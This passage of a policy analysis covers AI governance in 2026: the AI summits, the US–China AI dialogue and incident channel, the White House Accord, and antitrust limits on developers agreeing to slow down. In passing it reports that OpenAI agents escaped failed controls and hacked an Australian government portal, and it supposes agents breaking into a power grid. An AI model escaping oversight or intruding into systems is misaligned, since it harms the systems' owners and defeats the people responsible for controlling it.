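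The Seoul summit, which South Korea hosted with Britain, was more modest. Ministers agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, for example if it could help someone make a biological weapon. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, but France, the next host, had other priorities, and the Paris statement contained no thresholds.

### What companies promised in Seoul

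Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments alongside the Seoul meeting. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI from the United States, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu AI from China. Four more joined later, among them Nvidia. Each company promised that before the Paris summit it would publish a safety framework explaining which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level of risk. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

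By METR's count, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework by the end of 2025; Zhipu AI and France's Mistral were not among them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit opened, so the commitments can account for at most nine. Several of those appeared in the last days before the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline prompted companies to publish. xAI published only a draft in time and then missed its own deadline for the final version.

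The frameworks were weak. In 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues graded all twelve against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and none scored above 35 percent. The companies had agreed to much less than these criteria require, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, but a company could do very little and still claim to have kept it.

The most public accusation of a breach came in an open letter from sixty British parliamentarians, who said Google had violated the Seoul commitments. Google had made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March 2025 and published the accompanying safety document weeks later. It denied the accusation. Under the Seoul terms, companies were expected to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. The terms set no deadline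 for reporting on a new model and named nobody to rule on complaints.

Most of the security companies that signed the International Code of Conduct dropped out once certification began. The Seoul commitments have never reached the certification stage, and neither Britain nor South Korea offered contracts or other rewards to companies that complied. Outside researchers and journalists raised the chance of discovery (*p* in the earlier formula), but the loss from discovery (*L*) remained little more than bad publicity.

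### Why the United States and Britain refused the Paris text

France moved the summit's focus away from risk. According to BAKOM, the summit was about using AI in the public interest, and also about presenting France as an innovative technology centre. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France around the time of the meeting. China and India signed the closing statement, which called for open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable AI.

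US Vice President JD Vance gave the American reasons mainly in a speech. He said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". He also objected to foreign governments tightening rules on American technology companies and cautioned against partnerships with authoritarian states.

The British government said that it agreed with much of the statement, but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security. A spokesman denied that Britain was following Washington, though many observers suspected it was. Britain did sign separate Paris statements on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it was not boycotting the summit.

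If the British and US governments meant what they said, no small change to the draft would have satisfied both. Clearer language on global governance might have won over Britain, but it would have given Vance more to object to. France could go ahead without them because a summit text applies only to those who sign it, and it creates no legal duties even for them. But by The Korea Times' more recent figures, the signatories in Paris represented at most about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity.

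### New Delhi and the UN dialogue

India built its summit around three themes, People, Progress and Planet, and wanted poorer countries to share in the benefits of AI. The meeting was large and politically important. Prime Minister Narendra Modi and Brazil's President Lula attended the session at which Switzerland offered to host the next summit, Swissinfo reported. This time the United States, Britain and China all endorsed the declaration, which relied on voluntary cooperation. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said in New Delhi that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still endorse the declaration because the text did not require such governance.

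The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue in August 2025, along with a scientific panel to give governments shared evidence. More than 3,000 people came to the first meeting, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Its rules provided for a summary by the chairs instead of a negotiated agreement. No government has to accept such a summary, but it can record disagreements that a consensus text usually hides.

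The meeting took place in Switzerland, but the Swiss government did not control the agenda. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, spoke for about forty countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, a group that promotes human rights online. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that he asked for processes that gave companies and civil society a real role alongside governments.

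The main developers were barely involved. Tony Oweke, a former Kenyan adviser who helped to create the dialogue, told Stokel-Walker that technology companies kept asking governments to unite on AI safety but had "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" at the UN. People from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia did join a separate commission of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, as some of its more than forty founding members. But the commission's first meeting dealt with trust, access and practical uses of AI. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel, said that "a handful of AI companies and the few governments that host them" controlled the brakes.

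Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, suggested a narrower role for the UN, which would be to help countries detect AI incidents and share information about them so that each would not have to build its own system. This is similar to the incident-notice rule, but many more recipients would get the information, which could make developers more reluctant to report. Governments cannot easily give the dialogue stronger powers before its review in 2027 or 2028, although any member may propose a General Assembly resolution at any time.

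### What consensus can produce

The veto that consensus gives each government matters more as a meeting grows. Suppose that each government has a 98 percent chance of accepting a particular clause and decides independently. With 28 governments, as at Bletchley, the chance that all accept is

0.98²⁸ = 0.57.

With 163 delegations, the chance that all of them accept a clause falls to 4 percent. The actual decline would be less steep because governments often follow their allies, but a chair who needs everyone's agreement still has good reason to remove any clause that might offend someone. The remaining text usually describes a problem, sets out a shared vocabulary or promises further talks. A plenary can also commission a study, as at Bletchley, because a study doesn't commit any government to a policy.

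The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose 21 members include the United States and China, works by consensus. Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025) reported that its 2025 meeting in South Korea approved a pact on AI. President Trump had left before the leaders met, but Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reported that analysts saw American views in the closing declaration, which dropped the previous year's references to multilateralism and the World Trade Organization. A powerful member can weaken a text without attending the meeting if the others want to keep its support.

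Trump attended the APEC meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026 and told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his administration's term for AI. "We won't allow that to happen," he added. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reported that he also admitted in the speech that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. The day before, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. As long as Trump's position holds, no consensus meeting that includes the United States can adopt binding global rules on AI, however well its host prepares.

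Trump still accepted some international cooperation. Four days before his speech, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, had signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. The United States had chosen the partners, and China was not among them.

China wants AI to be governed mainly through the UN. President Xi Jinping has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials said could be based in Shanghai. Both proposals would give developing countries a say, but they would also suit China. In the General Assembly, each country has one vote and none has a veto, so the United States can be outvoted. In February 2026, the assembly appointed the members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

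Voting therefore lets the assembly act despite a single objector, but it cannot make the objector comply. The assembly can set up a panel without American consent because the panel's work does not depend on American laboratories, whereas a cap on training would depend on them almost entirely. Most members might see a UN forum as neutral while the US government sees it as biased, much as critics thought the Swiss talks on security companies suited the US and British governments better than the UN did.

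### The plans for Geneva in June 2027

The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". In August 2026 the Swiss government appointed the physicist Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate to coordinate preparations. She ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. Running CERN is good preparation for keeping many governments committed to one technical project, though CERN's members had already agreed to build something together.

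The main event of the 2027 Geneva summit will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and the Swiss government wants private companies to pay part of this. The Swiss Federal Council says in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) that their contributions "will not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes". The rule is sensible, because a developer that helped pay for the meeting could otherwise expect gentler treatment. But the announcement named nobody to enforce it, and companies have other ways to influence a host that wants their investment.

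Rösti, whose ministry leads the preparations, described the summit's most important aim as showing that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). He also favours minimal regulation and would let companies set many of the standards themselves. Thomas Schneider, the Swiss ambassador who spoke for the hosts in New Delhi, put more weight on diplomacy. "We will only be the facilitators," he said in *From New Delhi to Geneva* (Schneider, 2026). He promised to look first for areas where countries already shared a vision and were willing to make progress. That is a safe way to reach a declaration, but it postpones the hardest disputes.

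Swiss politicians have pressed for more. One motion in parliament asked the government to use the summit to start work on a legally binding agreement on the severe risks of the most capable models. The government opposed the motion but partly shared its concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Days later it accepted weaker motions from members of all six parliamentary groups. Under these, Switzerland would work in Geneva towards internationally coordinated minimum standards for extreme risks and support a network for independent evaluation and verification. cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an* reported that the lower house still had to vote on them.

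If Switzerland approves the motions, it will be neutral between the United States and China but will openly favour a particular outcome, as Mostafa Tolba did in the ozone talks. Tolba had American support for most of what he wanted, but Swiss officials would be asking a US president who had just promised to block global regulation to agree to minimum standards. The Swiss minister in charge would also be arguing for more rules than he has said he likes.

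### Whether ministers could negotiate in Geneva

Switzerland is inviting mainly the ministers responsible for AI instead of heads of state and government. Blick reported that the reason is cost. The drawback is that leaders can overrule their ministries, as Sadat did at Camp David, while a technology minister may have no authority over intelligence agencies or chip exports. *Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert* (Reich, 2026) reports that 22 heads of state and government called for stricter international oversight of the most capable systems in September 2026. Their ministers will have to make that case for them. Delegations can still reach an agreement without leaders present. Heads of delegation settled most of the Montreal Protocol, and omitting leaders' speeches leaves more time for work over the two days.

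The lack of a negotiating process before the summit is a bigger obstacle. Two days is too short to negotiate a text from scratch, though it is enough to finish one. Governments spent nine months on the Montreal Protocol and nearly three years on the Montreux Document. Rösti says he wants a joint declaration that the United Arab Emirates would develop further when it hosts in 2028. He said in Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) that Switzerland did not want to negotiate anything half-finished. This suggests that officials will settle the wording before the ministers arrive, and that the meeting would mainly confirm it.

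Handing the declaration to the next host is also risky. France did not continue the work on thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul, and the United Arab Emirates has no obligation to continue Switzerland's work. China may also have doubts about the UAE as host because it signed the San Francisco declaration with the United States. Switzerland could reduce this risk by keeping a small working group in Geneva after the summit, as it did for the Montreux Document.

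Real negotiation is still possible in the months before June if Gianotti obtains a mandate for it. She would need her own draft and a closed group that included the United States, China and a few developers. She would also have to report to the wider meeting often enough for other countries to accept the result. Her published tasks are to shape the summit's direction, bring in important participants and encourage initiatives. These don't rule out drafting, but they don't clearly authorize her to press a government for concessions.

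The subject would have to be something Washington does not regard as global regulation. A common form for reporting AI incidents might qualify, since Trump and Xi have already agreed in principle to a channel for urgent messages about them. Officials could define an incident, list the facts a first notice must contain and let each country decide whether to make reporting compulsory. Independent testing would be harder. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the Swiss parliament, writes in Inside IT's *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* that he wants Switzerland's National Test Institute for Cybersecurity to become a testing body whose findings are recognized internationally. A Chinese developer might trust Swiss testers more than American ones, but it would still have to let them examine its models.

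## The United States and China on AI: talks without a convener

The American and Chinese governments hold their official talks on AI without a convener. They choose the agenda and location themselves, and no third party drafts a text or keeps a record. In 2026 they agreed to set up a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, but each published its own account of what they had agreed.

### Geneva, Lima and a gap of two years

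The first official dialogue took place in Geneva in May 2024, six months after both governments recognised the need for one. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. The US sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Washington saw the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk, while Beijing saw them mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate.

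In Lima that November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the dialogue resumed, called this the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI.

The Geneva channel ended with the change of American administration in January 2025. A member of the outgoing administration had urged Donald Trump's team to continue the dialogue but found little interest, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The new administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026 because Mythos, a model from Anthropic, alarmed officials in both capitals. By then, the two leading AI powers had gone about two years without an official dialogue, as Xiao (2026) pointed out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI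 Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI. Hopes for the first session were modest. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, thought the officials might agree on basic terms, such as what defines a frontier model. The officials met in New York on 20 September, during trade talks led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered the AI talks in one sentence at the end.

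Xi's state visit to Washington ended five days later with agreement on the dialogue and the incident channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

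Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

### Two accounts of the same agreements

The table shows the American and Chinese statements side by side. The September wording comes from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

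| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both sides agreed on "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |
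| Human control (Shenzhen) | Humans involved in any military decision | AI should always remain under human control |

Some of these differences hardly matter. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American deadline but not the Chinese one, and neither side would have minded.

The two governments also differ over the name. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House said that both sides had agreed to replace it. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. Chinese officials kept saying "AI". A Reuters report in NDTV's *$30-Billion Tariff Cut, AI Dialogue* said that Beijing "valued" the American term, so English-language reports differ on how warmly Beijing replied. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more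 capable than people, so a future American administration could claim that a break-in by an ordinary AI agent was not an "SI incident".

The accounts of Shenzhen differ on substance. Bessent described the understanding in more than one way in the CNBC interview, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. He also said that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would require a person to take part when a single drone picks a target, while the other two would leave that decision to the drone.

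Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control but does not mention military decisions. Xi may still have agreed to what Bessent described, since governments often leave things out of their public accounts. Trump didn't clear this up. He said that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards, but when a reporter asked what that meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Carter and Begin had the same problem after Camp David, when they disagreed about how long Begin had promised to freeze new settlements and had no agreed text to consult.

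On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration repeating that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Analysts found the declaration vague, but the three governments had at least agreed on a common text.

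### The same negotiators for AI, trade and chips

Bessent and He lead the talks on both AI and trade. The AI dialogue was seventh on China's list of eight results from Washington, after tariff cuts and cooperation against drug trafficking and before two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo. Officials were preparing the next AI session within the trade consultations, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026).

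Under this arrangement, the AI negotiators meet often and can reach both presidents, but any trade dispute could affect their talks. The two countries' tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, and in late November the press reported that Washington was planning new tariffs on China and other countries.

Chips are the most direct link. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, including chips they rent in data centres abroad. Bessent's department wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent was therefore responsible both for cooperating with China on AI and for the latest attempt to hold Chinese AI back. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, according to *As Trump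 basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi still greeted Trump at the airport with a hug. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said that Beijing blamed divisions within the administration for the new controls and wanted to keep Trump on its side. The Chinese account of the meeting left out chips and called for more communication on AI safety. Two days later, United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed the next AI dialogue for 27 November, so the controls did not immediately stop the AI talks.

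They probably narrowed what the talks can achieve. Trump said on 20 November that the two countries could work on safeguards together, and that he would keep the limits on advanced chips. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted by Global Times, concluded that Washington wanted to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. On 1 December China's Commerce Ministry was still protesting about the remote-access rule, as well as American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*. Any limit on the computing power used for training would require China to disclose how much it has, which it will be reluctant to do while the United States is looking for loopholes through which Chinese companies obtain chips.

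### Does the incident channel work?

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the channel is operating. In mid-November, the governments still had to work out the details, according to *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* in The Straits Times. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the article, said the channel's value would depend on whether the text defined an "incident" and on "who sits at each end". Neither government has publicly answered either question, and it is unclear whether the dialogue planned for 27 November took place.

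A parallel military agreement suggests that the details could take a while. In September the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Their existing working groups on such subjects met in Washington and Shanghai in November. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that the memorandum was still unfinished at the start of December, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

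The channel's main purpose is to stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. A phone call alone cannot do this, because a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. The timing of the call can help. Suppose that AI agents from an American company break into a Chinese power grid, and that Beijing initially sees a 20 percent chance that Washington ordered it. Suppose also that Washington would warn Beijing before the Chinese noticed in 80 percent of accidents, but in only 10 percent of deliberate attacks. If an early warning comes, the chance that the break-in was deliberate falls to

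(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.03.

If no warning comes, the same calculation gives

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.53.

If Beijing expects Washington to use a channel, it will therefore find Washington's silence suspicious. That is dangerous if Washington stayed silent because it did not think the break-in counted as an incident, so the missing definition of "incident" matters.

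Washington might also stay silent because it did not know about the problem. The developer would usually learn of it first, but developers are not part of the talks, and the dialogue's announced leaders are all government officials. Technology executives attended the state banquet for Xi in September, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang attended the Beijing and Washington summits, but Nvidia sells chips and does not run the agents that might escape. For the channel to work, each government would need its own rule on how quickly companies must report such problems to it.

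Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit at Trump's Doral resort in Miami. China's ambassador in Seoul called Xi's attendance highly likely, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese envoy warns US-Korea alliance shouldn't become 'tool' against China* (2026). AsiaOne expected them to settle tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and the future of the trade truce at the summit. They could easily also agree on a definition of an incident and a contact on each side, but neither government has publicly promised to do so.

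### Whether to bring in a third party

There are good reasons to keep the talks bilateral. A government can more easily admit to one rival than to a hundred countries that a company lost control of its agents. The negotiators also have the authority to commit the two countries that hold most of the world's computing power for AI. And they have moved fairly quickly, going from agreeing to talk to agreeing on a channel in four months. The three powers in Moscow in 1963 were faster, though, finishing a treaty in ten days once their leaders had settled the main terms.

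A wider forum would also face Trump's opposition to global regulation. China prefers the United Nations, but its foreign ministry said in September that it was also willing to continue the bilateral dialogue (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Few experts expect the two governments to attempt an agreement ambitious enough to need a mediator. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A Chinese scholar quoted in aisafetychina's *China US launch AI dialogue* called a sweeping framework unrealistic and preferred narrow steps such as shared terminology and exchanges on testing.

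When the two governments talk without a convener, nobody else can check what they agreed or whether they are doing it. A third party could keep an agreed text, and independent evaluators could examine a company's logs after an incident, which would be more convincing than a denial over the phone. Verifying the military understanding would be far harder, since neither country will let outsiders watch how its armed forces choose targets.

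A third party might also help the talks continue when relations worsen or officials leave. The Geneva channel ended with the Biden administration, and the present one depends heavily on Trump's friendship with Xi. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be trouble while the two of them were in charge, The Straits Times reported, but Trump has only about two years left in office. However, a third party could only keep records and contacts. It could not make a new president use them, and holding the 2024 dialogue in Geneva did not keep it going.

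Other countries also have an interest in these talks. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into an Australian government data portal, and a channel between the United States and China would give Australia no warning of such an incident.

The United States and China could keep negotiating alone and still ask a third country to record what they agree. Algeria did this for the United States and Iran in 1981, when it issued a declaration listing each side's commitments. Switzerland could issue a similar one-page declaration for the incident channel, using both "AI" and "SI". The two governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident.

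## The White House Accord: a government convenes its own developers

On 29 September 2026, four days after Washington and Beijing announced their AI dialogue, President Trump hosted American technology executives at the White House. He and six of them signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The US government regulates, works with and investigates the executives' companies, so it had far more leverage over its guests than any host of an AI summit.

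Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* listed the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and Lisa Su of AMD attended but did not sign.

### From a private framework to a public accord

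The administration had already been dealing with the developers for months. In June Trump signed an order encouraging them to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to new models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). On 4 August officials met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to discuss how the government would review frontier models before release. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that they had no plan to publish the details. A coalition objected in September. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed full access to the framework while it worked on its own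 rules.

The White House did publish the accord, but none of its four commitments gives the government a part in checking models. Each company promised to:

1. monitor its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that they do not hack into systems;
2. empower an internal team to check that these controls work;
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
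4. designate an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The text adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). When reporters asked Trump whether the accord was binding, he said it was "morally" binding. The accord creates no common auditor and specifies no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out, so two companies with very different safeguards could both claim to comply.

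### Less than Amodei wanted

The blog AI Central complained that the accord commits its signatories to less than any of them had publicly demanded that month. This is true of Anthropic. Amodei wanted coordination on pace and evaluators with lasting, employee-like access, but the accord sets no limit on pace, and an auditor who visited once a year would satisfy it. The complaint is wrong about Nvidia. Huang wanted the industry to go as fast as it could, so a text that both he and Amodei could sign had to leave pace out.

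AI Central also argued that every frontier developer already has safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If so, the accord changes little, though its third commitment may be more demanding than it looks. Outside evaluators often test what a model can do, but under the accord they would judge whether the company's controls work. Auditing those controls is sensible, because failed controls allowed OpenAI's agents to escape in July.

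President Biden's White House had obtained similar promises three years earlier. Seven companies made them in July 2023 and eight more that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies agreed to test models internally and externally before release, guard against cyberattacks and insider threats, label AI-generated content and share information about risks. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists every signatory of the 2026 accord except xAI. It also lists Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir, whose executives or founders came to the White House in 2026 but did not sign.

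The accord gives auditors and company boards a larger role than the 2023 commitments did. But none of its four commitments requires a company to tell anyone outside it except its auditor about risks. A developer whose agents broke into a rival's computers could report this to its board and fix the problem without warning the rival. The 2023 commitments came closer to requiring companies to notify others of incidents.

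The earlier round also led to a more lasting arrangement among companies. Soon after the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to support safety research, develop best practices and share information, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*.

### The dates set in December

On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies to discuss how to carry out the accord. According to the White House statement on the results, quoted by CNA (2026), each company has until 31 December 2026 to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review its compliance.

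The companies "agreed" to hire auditors and "committed" to minimum standards, but they will only "aim" to hold the board review, which is the step most likely to show whether a company has done the rest. The order is also odd, because the auditors will start up to a month before the companies must have the standards. The auditors could use that time to help improve the standards, or they could have nothing yet to measure a company against.

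The dates are still an improvement on the September text, which had none. In January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. The terms that CNA reported don't require a company to publish the auditor's findings or penalise it for missing a date. But a deadline can work without a penalty, as the Seoul deadline for safety frameworks apparently did.

### Why competitors cannot simply agree to slow down

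Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. The Supreme Court reads this as a ban on unreasonable restraints only. Courts treat price fixing, market division and agreements to restrict output as illegal *per se*, without asking whether the agreement did any good. They judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits to competition against its harm.

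If two developers promised each other to wait six months before training their next models, a court could call this an agreement to restrict output and condemn it without considering safety. Holland & Knight contrasts such a promise with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable, which a judge would view very differently.

Good intentions are a poor defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the claim that competition itself was dangerous. Developers who said that racing each other was unsafe would be making much the same argument as the society.

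Congress has created some exceptions, and the most relevant is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. It guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research ventures under the rule of reason. If the members notify the government, they are also liable only for actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. But the act generally does not cover agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, as pacing would. Developers could probably use the act to build a common test for dangerous capabilities, but each would still have to decide on its own what to do when a model failed it.

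On 18 September, before the accord existed, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported their argument that the companies' agreement to slow down dates from 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and the heads of the other three endorsed it. The plaintiffs say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They also cite the July statement by the developers' employees as a sign of earlier coordination.

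The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies controlled its safety.

Plaintiffs may struggle to prove that there was an agreement. The executives were responding publicly to an essay, and none of them is known to have promised the others a date or a limit. The July statement asked the government to act, and American law generally lets competitors lobby together. The regular meetings promised in the accord could give later plaintiffs better evidence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) also notes this risk.

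### What a government convener can add

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem. He suggested that the government mediate talks among developers "or at least enable" them by issuing a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety.

Official approval alone is not a waiver. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known about and approved their programme. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because they had not obtained it in the way Congress had specified. Trump's signature on the accord would therefore be a weak defence if the companies used their meetings to slow each other down. His administration could decide not to prosecute, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue. Full protection would require an act of Congress.

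A foundation or a Swiss official could offer even less. The Sherman Act would still apply to American companies that held the talks in Geneva if their agreement affected customers in the United States. Shuttle mediation would not solve the problem either, because courts can find a conspiracy among competitors who coordinate through a go-between. Mediators are useful to governments because they let them exchange limits confidentially, but if companies did the same, the exchange could be used as evidence against them.

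Private and foreign conveners can still help with steps that don't restrict anyone's output. Holland & Knight notes that a company can admit embedded evaluators without coordinating with its competitors. A rule on incident notices should also be fairly safe if the notices describe the failure and leave out plans for future models.

### Partner, regulator and investigator

The US government favours all six companies over their Chinese competitors, and it also wants rapid American progress under light rules. Its delegation promoted American AI abroad at the New Delhi summit in February, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In September Trump called warnings about the dangers of AI a "HOAX". On the day of the accord, Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead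 of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). Trump wanted less restraint than some of the companies he had invited, whereas Mostafa Tolba had wanted deeper cuts in CFCs than most governments in those negotiations would accept.

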